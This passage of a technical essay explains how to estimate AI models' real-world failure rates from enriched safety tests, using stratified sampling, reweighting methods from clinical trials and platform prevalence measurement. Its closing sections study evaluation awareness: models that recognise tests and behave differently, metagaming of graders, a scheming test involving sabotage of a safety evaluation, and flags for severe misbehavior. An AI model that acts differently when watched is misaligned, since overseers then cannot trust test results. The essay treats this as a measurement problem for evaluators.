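To calculate the allocation, the developer needs the failure rates it is trying to measure, so it uses guesses or results from an earlier sample. Neyman warned that a wrong allocation can do worse than sampling every stratum in proportion to its size. He also advised against making it a rule to drop low-rate strata. In a survey of Polish workers, areas where only 5% of people were workers might contain as many workers in total as areas with 60%, and their family conditions might be very different. In the example above, the two strata contain about the same number of failures, and those in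 the low-risk stratum may well be of a kind the classifier was not built to recognize.

The gain from enrichment depends on the share of all failures that fall in the high-risk stratum. The table shows how many randomly sampled conversations would be as informative as 10,000 stratified ones, assuming failures are rare and 1% of traffic is high risk.

| Share of failures in the high-risk stratum | Equal split | Neyman allocation | Low-risk share of Neyman sample |
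|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (a useless score) | 5,100 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 50% (the example) | 10,000 | 17,000 | 91% |
| 90% | 46,000 | 60,000 | 77% |
| 99% | 250,000 | 250,000 | 50% |

The estimate improves greatly only when the high-risk stratum contains nearly all failures. A classifier that puts half of all failures into 1% of the traffic barely improves it, even though that classifier is good by most standards. The developer can't confirm that the stratum contains nearly all failures without checking many low-risk conversations for ones the classifier missed. Social media companies have similar difficulty measuring *recall*, the share of rule-breaking content that their moderation catches. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling for reporting recall under that European Union law, because the simplest approach could burden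 companies disproportionately.

A developer usually wants to measure many behaviors with one sample, and the best allocation for one may be bad for another. A classifier for weapons requests is unlikely to help find false claims about finished work. For those claims, an equal split based on weapons risk would be like the first row of the table, where 10,000 graded conversations are only as informative as 5,100 random ones. According to *Stratification*, survey agencies more often sample in proportion to stratum size, partly because Neyman allocation generally adds little accuracy. It can add much more for rare failures, but only with a score as good as those in the last two rows.

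### Conversations that could not have been sampled

Weighting cannot account for a kind of conversation whose sampling probability is zero. Suppose 5% of conversations include attached files, the developer cannot replay them, and the weighted failure rate for the other 95% is 0.04%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.038%, if no conversation with a file is a failure, to 5.04%, if every one is. Narrowing that range requires other data or an assumption. For example, if conversations with files failed ten times as often as the rest, the overall rate would be 0.058%.

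Williams and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving such conversations out of their target distribution, so the failure rate in the excluded traffic remains unknown.

A selection rule can also create zero probabilities less obviously. If a developer tests only conversations with risk scores above some cutoff, everything below the cutoff has no chance of selection, however large the test set grows. Sending only flagged outputs to human reviewers creates the same problem. In both cases, adding even a small random sample of what the rule excludes makes weighting possible again. Where nobody recorded the sampling probabilities, analysts have to estimate the weights, as medical researchers do when they apply a clinical trial's results to other patients.

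Very small selection probabilities satisfy the proof, but they can make the estimate from a single sample far too low or too high. If 1,000 failures of one type each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection, about 99% of samples would contain none of them, and the estimated number of failures would be 1,000 too low. About 1% of samples would contain one, which would count as 100,000 failures and make the estimate 99,000 too high. The average over all samples is right, but a developer draws only one sample, and its estimate would almost certainly be too low.

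### Why the case-control correction needs the rate as an input

Sometimes a developer has a file of confirmed failures and a sample of acceptable conversations, but doesn't know what fraction of all failures the file contains. Epidemiologists often work with similar data in *case-control* studies, where they recruit people with a disease and people without it, then compare the two groups' past exposures.

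The standard tool is logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of failure as $\alpha + \beta x$, where $x$ is some feature of the conversation. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can fit this model to case-control data as if they had followed a population over time, and still get correct odds ratios with correct standard errors. The intercept $\alpha$, however, is wrong. If failures enter the data with probability $\pi_1$ and acceptable conversations with probability $\pi_0$, the odds of failure in the data are $\pi_1/\pi_0$ times the true odds for every kind of conversation. That factor cancels out of odds ratios but adds $\ln(\pi_1/\pi_0)$ to the intercept.

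King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommended corrections for studies of wars, epidemics and other rare events. One of them subtracts the error from the fitted intercept $\hat\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \hat\alpha - \ln\!\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right].$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of failures in the data, which the developer can count, and $\tau$ is the share in the whole population. For an AI developer, $\tau$ is the deployment rate.

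Suppose the data contain 500 failures and 500 acceptable conversations. In 300 of the failures, but only 100 of the acceptable conversations, the user had repeated a request after a refusal. The odds of failure are $300/100 = 3$ with a repeated request and $200/400 = 0.5$ without one, so the odds ratio is 6. If the developer enters a deployment failure rate of 0.04%, the corrected model gives failure rates of 0.12% with a repeated request and 0.02% without one. Entering 0.4% instead gives 1.2% and 0.2%. Both versions fit the 1,000 conversations equally well, so the developer cannot tell from these data which deployment rate is right.

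Zelig, a statistics package that implements the method, makes the case-control correction only if the user supplies $\tau$, either as one number or as a range. A developer who knew both $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ could use them to calculate the deployment rate, but it would be simpler to weight each failure by $1/\pi_1$.

Case-control data are still useful for finding which features make failures more likely. A developer could use the odds ratios to build a risk score, then stratify a random sample of real traffic by that score.

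### How YouTube, Facebook and Pinterest measure rule-breaking content

Large platforms have used random samples for years to estimate how often people see content that breaks their rules. YouTube's *Violative View Rate* is the share of views that go to videos violating its guidelines, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and combines their decisions into an estimate.

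Google paid Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the statistics. Barnett (2021) reports in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* that YouTube divides views into five strata. Four are ranges of a classifier's risk score, and the fifth is for videos without a score, such as very recent uploads, which would otherwise have no chance of selection. Each day YouTube resets the sample sizes using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. Barnett suggested considering a shorter window, such as 30 days, because a 90-day average could be out of date when rates change quickly.

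He illustrated the method with an invented population similar to YouTube's and a daily sample of 4,000 views. The last column follows from his figures.

| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Share of sample | Share of all violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 52.5% | 20% |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 20.7% | 25% |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 14.6% | 25% |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 6.4% | 25% |
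| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 5.9% | 5% |

These sample sizes match Neyman allocation. The standard error is 0.054 percentage points on a true rate of 0.20%, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size, so the 4,000 views give the same precision as about 6,900 random ones. The gain is modest because the riskiest 1% of views contains only a quarter of the violations. Barnett also tried nine strata, which lowered the standard error only to 0.052.

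YouTube's estimate is precise mainly because reviewers check so many views. For the first quarter of 2021, it published an estimate of 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 points. At 4,000 views a day, a quarter's estimate requires about 364,000 human reviews. A model failure that occurs once in 10,000 turns is 18 times rarer, so estimating its rate with the same relative precision would require about 6.6 million reviews, assuming a similarly good risk score. Barnett found the method statistically sound, but he had no access to YouTube's data or code and did not assess the classifier or the reviewers.

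These platforms count views because a rule-breaking post that nobody sees does little harm. Facebook (2019) explains that a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to enter its sample as a post seen once. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) put hate speech at 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views between July and September of that year. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so counting turns is the nearest equivalent to counting views.

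Pinterest's system is closer to what an AI developer would build, because a language model labels the sampled content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which the company has run daily for over a year. Pinterest gives each item its own sampling probability, based on its number of views and its risk score, instead of using a few strata. It then divides by that probability when estimating prevalence. Items without a score typically get the day's median score, which keeps new content in the sample. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk score raised the share of sampled items that violated policy by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas.

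When Pinterest updates its risk model, it estimates the violation rate with both the old and the new scores. The weights should correct for either score, so the two estimates should differ only by sampling error. An AI developer could run the same check whenever it changes the classifier that selects its test cases. Pinterest also monitors an *effective sample size*, calculated from the weights $w_i$ as $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, which falls as the weights become more uneven. For the two-stratum example it is 5,100 out of 10,000, which matches the earlier table's figure for a useless score. This measure is too low when the score is good, because it doesn't account for any link between the score and the failures.

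As in the worked example, Dobi and colleagues report that a few items with large weights can have an outsized effect on the day's estimate when violations are very rare. Pinterest stores the sampled items so that people can recheck them. In many policy areas, though, borderline labeling decisions and shifts in what people post change the estimate from day to day more than sampling error does, and a larger sample doesn't fix labeling problems.

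The measured rate also depends on what the rules count as a violation. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised the Violative View Rate in early 2025. An AI developer that widened its definition of a failure between two models would see a similar rise, even if the models behaved identically.

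## Reweighting methods from clinical trials

Few enriched sets come with recorded sampling probabilities. Without them, a developer has to estimate the weights by comparing the test cases with real traffic. Medical researchers developed methods for this because the patients in a trial differ from those who later get the treatment. Eligibility rules exclude some people, recruiters never reach others, and some of those invited refuse. If a drug works best in younger patients and the trial enrolls mostly young people, the average result will overstate the benefit for older patients.

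### Trials that recruit the sickest patients

Part of the difference is deliberate. The FDA's 2019 guidance *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* defines enrichment as selecting patients by some characteristic so that a trial is more likely to detect a drug's effect. Trial designers can reduce noise by excluding patients whose symptoms fluctuate. They can also recruit patients who are likely to have the bad outcome the drug is meant to prevent (*prognostic enrichment*) or patients who are likely to respond to the drug (*predictive enrichment*).

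Prognostic enrichment most closely resembles an enriched safety test. In the guidance's example, a drug that cuts mortality from 10% to 5% in high-risk patients has the same relative effect as one that cuts it from 1% to 0.5% in low-risk patients. But the absolute effect is ten times as large, so a smaller trial can detect it. The first large trial of the heart failure drug enalapril needed only 253 very ill patients, because 44% of the placebo group died within six months. Later trials in milder disease, with yearly event rates of about 15% and 5% on placebo, needed 2,000 to 4,000 patients. Quoting 44% as the death rate for heart failure in general would be the same mistake as reading a Challenging Prompts score as a deployment rate.

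Predictive enrichment changes the relative effect too. If a drug works in only a quarter of patients, its average effect in unselected patients is a quarter as large as in those who respond. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so an unselected trial needs 16 times as many people. A safety test has a predictive element if its designers choose prompts where they expect a fix to help. That may partly explain why OpenAI's October 2025 update cut failures related to psychosis and mania by more on the hard set than in production. The two kinds of enrichment can also overlap, as when enalapril had a larger relative effect in the sickest patients.

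### Weights from the odds of being in the test

To apply a trial's results to other patients, researchers pool the trial data with a sample of the target population and estimate how likely a person with given characteristics is to be in the trial. Cole and Stuart (2010) used weights based on this probability to generalize an HIV trial, and Westreich and colleagues (2017) described a version for target populations separate from the trial. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) explains the method and compares it with alternatives.

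For a model test, let $x$ be the measured features of a case and $r(x)$ the share of pooled cases with those features that come from the test set. Each test case gets a weight equal to the inverse of its odds of being in the test:

$$w(x) = \frac{1-r(x)}{r(x)}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In a trial, the weight also divides by the patient's chance of getting the treatment in question. A model test doesn't need that factor, because the model answers every prompt.

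Suppose a test has 800 adversarial prompts, on which the model fails 10% of the time, and 200 ordinary prompts, on which it fails 0.5% of the time. The developer pools them with 100,000 random turns from real use, of which 1% are adversarial.

| | Adversarial | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 800 | 200 |
| Failures in the test | 80 | 1 |
| Real turns | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Odds of being in the test | 0.8 | 0.002 |
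| Weight of each test prompt | 1.25 | 495 |
| Weighted failures | 100 | 495 |

The raw failure rate is 81 in 1,000, or 8.1%. The weighted rate is 595 in 100,000, or about 0.6%. With a single two-valued label, this is the same as weighting each stratum by its share of real use. The odds become useful when there are many features, some of them continuous, so no stratum would contain enough cases. A developer would then estimate $r(x)$ with logistic regression or another classifier.

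The weights should add up to roughly the number of real cases, as they do here: $800 \times 1.25 + 200 \times 495 = 100{,}000$. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend this check because a large discrepancy means the model for $r(x)$ is wrong or the test lacks some kinds of case.

The formula in the previous section gives an effective sample size of 204. Nearly all of the weight falls on 200 prompts, and most of the estimate comes from one failure. By the same calculation as before, one failure in 200 is compatible with an ordinary rate of up to 2.4%. Adding another 10,000 adversarial prompts would leave the effective sample size at 204.

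Capping the largest weights makes an estimate more stable but changes what it measures. *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population* capped weights at the 99th percentile when applying a screening trial's results to a target group with a median age of 63, compared with 60 in the trial. In a safety test, the largest weights usually belong to ordinary prompts, so a cap shifts the estimate back toward the rate on adversarial prompts. If the weights in the example are scaled to average 1, an ordinary prompt has a weight of 4.95. Capping that weight at 1 would raise the estimate from 0.6% to 0.95%.

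### What the weights assume

The weighted rate equals the deployment rate, apart from sampling error, under three assumptions:

- Cases that are alike on the measured features have the same expected outcome in the test and in real use.
- Every kind of case in the target distribution has some chance of appearing in the test.
- Being studied does not itself change the outcome.

Test results and unlabeled traffic are not enough to check the assumption about similar cases. Dahabreh and colleagues call it strong and untestable, and advise using subject knowledge to judge it.

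A developer can partly check whether the test covers every kind of case by looking for features that are common in traffic but absent from the test. Weighting cannot restore absent features, as *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) points out for medical prediction models.

Reweighting assumes that being studied does not itself change the outcome, which can be false even for patients. *Does HAART Efficacy Translate to Effectiveness?* reports that, at one clinic in the early years of combination therapy for HIV, being in a trial affected how well treatment worked. A language model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

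### Ordinary prompts that were picked for difficulty

Suppose instead that the designers picked the 200 ordinary prompts because they looked difficult, and that the model fails on only 0.01% of ordinary turns in real use. The true deployment rate is then $0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.99 \times 0.0001$, or 0.11%. The raw rate was 74 times too high. Weighting removes most of that error, but the weighted rate is still more than five times too high.

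The developer could not detect this from the data, because the test results and weights are the same as before, and the weighted test set still matches real traffic exactly on the one measured label. *proxymate* (2026), a method for diagnosing and adjusting estimates based on proxy labels, checks whether the sample resembles the target, whether the weights are stable and whether weighting narrows the gap in measured features. Those checks are worth running, but they would miss an unmeasured difference in difficulty.

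The probability of a harmful answer can vary widely within a group. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used xAI's Grok-3 to reword harmful requests without changing their meaning, and found that this could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If wording alone can have that effect, a label such as "asks about explosives" leaves most of the variation unmeasured.

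Measuring difficulty would expose the problem. Suppose 2% of ordinary turns are as hard as the test prompts and fail 0.5% of the time, while the rest never fail, giving an overall ordinary failure rate of 0.01%. Once the developer labels both test prompts and real turns by difficulty, they can see that the test contains no easy ordinary prompts, although these make up 97% of real use. Reweighting still can't make up for the missing prompts, but the developer now knows which ones to add.

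*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different styles, which may succeed more often on easy questions than on hard ones. To correct for this, it measured each original question's difficulty by several models' average score, grouped the questions by that average, and weighted the groups to match their shares of the original benchmark. An AI developer could do the same with real conversations, measuring difficulty by how often older models fail across several models or repeated runs.

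### Outcome models and doubly robust estimates

An analyst can also fit an *outcome model* $g(x)$, which predicts the chance of failure from a case's features, and average its predictions over real traffic instead of weighting the test cases. This estimate is usually steadier because no single case gets a huge weight. However, the outcome model must extrapolate to any kind of case missing from the test set, and its predictions there may be wrong.

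A *doubly robust* estimate combines the two methods. It starts from the outcome model's average prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors that the model made on the test cases:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{real } j} g(x_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{test } i} w(x_i)\,\bigl(y_i - g(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the number of real cases. Suppose the outcome model in the original example wrongly predicts failure rates of 8% for adversarial prompts and 1% for ordinary ones. Its average over real traffic is 1.07%. The weighted errors are $0.01 \times (10\% - 8\%) + 0.99 \times (0.5\% - 1\%)$, or −0.475 percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 0.595%. If the outcome model were right and the weights wrong, the errors would average out to zero in each group, and the wrong weights would do no harm.

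*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) shows that when both the weights and the outcome model are wrong, the remaining error is the average product of the two mistakes. If the ordinary prompts in the example also had half their proper weight, the estimate would be 0.84%. Combining the methods doesn't protect against hidden selection on difficulty, because the weights and the outcome model use the same measured features.

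Dahabreh and colleagues ran simulations with 200 trial participants and strong selection. Compared with the outcome model's estimate, the weighted estimate had about 15 times the variance and the doubly robust estimate had about twice the variance. The researchers specified all the models correctly, so these figures measure only precision. They recommend dividing the weights by their sum, as in the first formula of this section, because the unscaled version can be much noisier and can give a rate above 100%.

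The same methods have been hard to apply to text. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse et al., 2025) tested them on conversations whose true average rating was known. In one experiment, the rated conversations came mostly from users asked to raise controversial topics, while the target was unguided conversation. GPT-5 rated helpfulness from 1 to 100 in place of human raters. In the other experiment, people rated harmfulness from 1 to 4, and the rated conversations involved one kind of harm while the target conversations involved several. The table gives the average error in rating points.

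| Method | Helpfulness, 1–100 | Harmfulness, 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0.17 |
| Outcome model | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Doubly robust, best version | 0.46 | 0.02 |

Weighting alone did worse than no correction. Guerdan and colleagues did not rescale the weights by their sum, which may explain part of the 25-point error. They also stress that weights are hard to estimate from text. Their best version estimated each weight directly rather than as a ratio of two estimated probabilities. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time for helpfulness and 86% of the time for harmfulness. These were average ratings, and we shouldn't expect the same accuracy for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 turns.

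### Levels need more than differences

Trials usually measure a difference between treatments. Suppose a trial's patients are sicker than others in some unrecorded way that adds 5 percentage points to their risk of death on either treatment. If 20% die on the old treatment and 15% on the new one, the rates outside the trial would be 15% and 10%. Both death rates are too high in the trial, but the difference between them is 5 points in either setting. Dahabreh and colleagues show that a difference can be carried over to people outside the trial under weaker assumptions than the rate for each treatment can, because errors common to both groups cancel.

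A deployment rate is measured in a single group, so analysts need to adjust for every feature that affects the outcome and is distributed differently in the study and the target population. Estimating a treatment effect requires adjusting only for features that change the effect, because errors shared by the treatment and control groups cancel when one group's outcome is subtracted from the other's.

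Dahabreh and colleagues analyzed a heart surgery trial that 780 of 2,099 eligible patients had agreed to join. Within the trial, 17.4% of patients assigned to surgery died within ten years, compared with 20.4% of those assigned to medication alone. For the patients who declined, the doubly robust estimates were 18.7% and 20.1%. The difference between treatments was 3.0 points in the trial and 1.4 points among those who declined, although both confidence intervals included zero. The adjustments were small because participants and non-participants had similar measured characteristics, and red-team prompts and ordinary chats are rarely that similar.

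For rare model failures, even the difference between two models' failure rates may not carry over from the test to deployment. If hard prompts raise every model's failure rate fiftyfold, two models with real rates of 0.01% and 0.02% will fail on 0.5% and 1% of test prompts. The test overstates the difference by a factor of 50 but preserves the ratio. A developer could then forecast a new model's deployment rate by multiplying the old model's measured deployment rate by the ratio of the new model's test rate to the old model's.

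The forecast depends on hard prompts affecting both models equally, and they often don't. For violent wrongdoing, applying this method to GPT-5's real rate and the two models' Challenging Prompts scores forecasts 80 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.1, four times the rate that Williams and colleagues measured.

The procedure in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) treats ranking models separately from estimating their absolute scores. Landesberg and Narayan compared five model configurations on 4,961 prompts, using an inexpensive automated score calibrated against a small set of more trusted labels. For each configuration, they used a few trusted labels to check whether the calibration still held. It failed for one they had deliberately made unhelpful, so the procedure did not report an absolute score for that configuration.

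They also found that a high effective sample size can be misleading. They reweighted one configuration's saved responses, rather than prompts, to estimate how another configuration would perform. Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80% of the actual sample size, yet the estimates ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, no better than chance. For configurations that differed substantially from the original, only 19 to 49% of the saved responses resembled what the new configuration would typically write. Similarly, a safety test with no conversations in Thai could have perfectly even weights but would provide no information about failures in Thai.

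### Which features to measure

Topic and language are fairly easy to label in both test sets and traffic. Tool access matters because some failures require a tool. For example, GPT-5.1 could misuse its browser as a calculator only when it had a browser. Conversation length matters if a model is more likely to fail late in a long exchange.

User intent is probably the most important feature for dangerous requests, and the hardest to measure. Test designers know which prompts they wrote as attacks, but analysts of real traffic have to estimate intent with a classifier. If a model fails on 0.01% of ordinary turns and 10% of adversarial ones, raising the estimated share of adversarial turns from 1% to 2% nearly doubles the estimated failure rate in deployment, from 0.11% to 0.21%.

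Analysts can also turn each conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Guerdan and colleagues compressed their embeddings to 15 numbers and got stable results with 12 or more. Shi and colleagues combined embeddings with features such as language and length in their test on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Embeddings capture more than a topic label does, but they may not capture what makes a prompt hard for a new model.

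Dahabreh and colleagues warn that adding a feature which strongly predicts participation but doesn't affect the outcome makes the weights more variable without reducing bias. In a safety test, such a feature could be a formatting habit of the people who wrote its prompts. If a classifier can separate test prompts from real ones almost perfectly, the two sets overlap little, and a few test cases will get enormous weights.

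### Attempts to match tests to real use

The simplest published correction multiplies a model's failure rate on each topic by how often the topic comes up. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) does this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. Models refused requests for sexual content about as often as requests involving violence or extremism. After the adjustment, the estimated frequency of failures was ten times higher for sexual content, because users ask for it more often. The real rates that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 show a similar pattern.

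The paper does not present its figures as precise risk estimates. The calculation treats benchmark prompts as typical of real requests on the same topic, but they may well be more blatant. It also counts every non-refusal as a failure, although many real questions about violence deserve an answer.

Some researchers skip the adjustment. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of incidents by multiplying the average failure rate on 90 test prompts by the expected number of queries. This is correct only if real queries fail as often as the 90 prompts do. Running each prompt many times, as the paper does, gives a precise rate only for those prompts.

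For general ability tests, the mix of questions has a modest effect. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) scored 15 models on questions drawn at random and on questions matched to the mix of topics in Chatbot Arena. No English score moved by more than 2.5 percentage points, though some rankings changed. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B scored higher than its Qwen3-30B on the random mix (73.4% to 72.6%) but lower on the Arena mix (72.7% to 74.4%). *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) also found that the mix of prompts affects rankings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In the adversarial example, by contrast, changing the mix moved the estimate by a factor of 14, because one group's failure rate was 20 times the other's.

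*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that evaluators can estimate a model's absolute performance from old test data, without fresh samples, only if a small number of common cases make up most of the target distribution. The paper cites a finding that more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks, so real usage may partly meet this condition.

Even if an evaluation set covers most of the traffic, the part it leaves out, such as conversations with attached files, could contain most of the rare failures.

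### Bounds on what nobody measured

When a feature is known for the test but not for real traffic, an analyst can try a range of plausible values for its frequency in real traffic. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* develops methods for this problem in clinical trials, where researchers often know less about the target population than about the participants. In the original example, raising the adversarial share of real use from 0.1% to 5% increases the estimate only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

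Selection on difficulty is harder to bound because it can affect the failure rate within every group, but the developer can still calculate how much it would matter. The table shows what the deployment failure rate would be if the model failed less often on real prompts than on test prompts with the same label.

| Ordinary prompts in real use | Adversarial prompts fail as often as in the test | Adversarial prompts fail a fifth as often |
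|---|---|---|
| Fail as often as in the test | 0.60% | 0.52% |
| Fail a tenth as often | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Fail a fiftieth as often | 0.11% | 0.03% |

The result varies twentyfold, and the test cannot narrow the range. If the developer assumes that real prompts are never harder than test prompts with the same label, the weighted rate becomes an upper bound, apart from sampling error. This assumption is reasonable when the test's designers looked for hard cases, but it fails for weaknesses they didn't know about.

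A small random sample would narrow the range more than any reanalysis of the test. If the ordinary failure rate were 0.5%, a random sample of 600 ordinary turns would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the test's ordinary prompts were harder than real ones, although it could not distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.01%.

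## Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

Reweighting assumes that a model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from a real user. This assumption can be false when the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*.

Suppose a developer's test requests match real ones in every respect, including topic and difficulty, but the files and tools around them look fake. The model fails on 10% of requests it thinks are real and 1% of those it thinks are tests. It recognizes 60% of the test requests and never mistakes a real request for a test. Its failure rate on the test is then $0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 4.6\%$, less than half the deployment rate of 10%. If the model were instead less careful when it thought nothing was real, and failed on 20% of those requests, its failure rate on the test would be 16%.

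Reweighting cannot correct either estimate, because a weight only changes how much an observed outcome counts. Let $y_i^{\text{test}}$ be the outcome of case $i$ in the test and $y_i^{\text{use}}$ the outcome if a real user had sent the same request. Even with ideal weights, the estimate is off by the average of $y_i^{\text{test}} - y_i^{\text{use}}$ over the target distribution. The test does not record $y_i^{\text{use}}$ for any case.

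Medical trials have a similar problem with *participation effects*. For example, patients may take their pills more reliably when they know that researchers are watching. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) compares evaluation awareness to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to change their behavior under observation.

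In a medical trial, a participation effect cancels when researchers compare the treatment groups, as do other errors common to both groups. But two models may recognize tests at very different rates, so even a comparison between models can be wrong. Unlike medical researchers, however, model evaluators can run the same model on the same prompt with and without the signs of a test.

### Three measures of evaluation awareness

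Published figures on evaluation awareness may describe whether a detector can tell test transcripts from real ones, whether the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, or whether believing it is being tested changes its behavior. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published measurements for GPT-5.2 on real ChatGPT traffic, simulated deployment and traditional tests. They also counted *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how a grader or overseer will treat an answer.

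| Source of transcripts | Approximate number | Detector says "test" | Reasoning mentions a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 224,000–300,000 | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 1,000 | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 3,000 | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
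| AIME (contest mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 810 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector was a separate run of GPT-5.2 that read each finished transcript and classified it as a test or real use. It often relied on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic came largely from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A contest problem is easy to recognize when the model is asked to classify it, but that doesn't show that the model thought about being tested while solving it. Similarly, AISI found that two Claude models could both tell tests from deployment when prompted, but a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness than Sonnet 4.5.

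The monitor checked the model's reasoning for awareness of *alignment* tests, so the zeros for coding and mathematics are unsurprising. The 26.80% for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 tests in that group, in which the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 43.68% of about 6,000 runs of that test. The rate across the other 14 tests was about 1.8%. It was zero in eight of them, although the detector labeled more than 99% of the transcripts in each of those eight as tests.

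Williams and colleagues also had a monitor rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model's stated awareness of being tested influenced its decisions. The average was 1.14 in scheming tests and 0.0006 in real traffic. Most of that gap arose because the model mentioned a test more often in the scheming tests. When it did mention one, the ratings were near the top of the scale in both settings. Reading the model's reasoning also can't show what it would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

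Models can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public weights. In each, they found a pattern of internal activity that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. The correlation between the strength of that pattern on a prompt and whether the model mentioned a test did not exceed 0.19 in any model or layer.

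In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints, an optional kind of annotation, more often in test-like settings. They then resampled the models' reasoning until their detector found no mention of evaluation. The gap in type-hint use between test and deployment was still 7.0 percentage points in the main model and 65.3 in a smaller one. Because they trained the gap in deliberately, the result shows that recognising a test can change a model's behavior even when its reasoning doesn't mention it, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

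Developers have begun to check whether their own models recognise tests without saying so. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, Anthropic used a method that translates a model's internal activity into text, and its readings for test awareness were above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. The method also gave readings of 4% on deployment data, so a reading barely above 5% is weak evidence of awareness.

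### Awareness in GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding tasks

GPT-5.2 mentioned testing no more often in simulated chats than in real ones. OpenAI also replayed its employees' coding tasks with newer models, using another language model to imitate the tools. But in these replays, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

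The gap between 9.6% and 0.76% shouldn't be attributed entirely to an unrealistic simulation, because the original traffic came from a mix of models and Astra may mention tests more often in any setting. In Apollo Research's tests, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. OpenAI puts more weight on a direct check of realism, in which a judge saw the original run beside Astra's simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

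Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehavior and Sol received 73. Astra mentioned a test in about 5,200 of the 54,218 tasks. If test awareness prevented all severe misbehavior in those tasks, and they were otherwise typical, Astra would have received only about four more flags without it. To account for the whole difference of 39 flags, Astra would have to misbehave severely in 0.75% of those tasks when unaware of a test, which is twelve times its overall rate. That is possible if Astra mentions a test mainly in tasks that contain an obvious temptation to misbehave.

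### Dropping the tasks where a model mentioned a test

OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model's reasoning had shown signs of test awareness. Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol on these tasks, compared with 53% fewer overall. With so few flags, the overall reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so the two figures are indistinguishable.

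The restricted comparison shows that Astra's advantage doesn't depend on the tasks where one of the models mentioned a test. The data still include tasks where a model recognized the test without saying so.

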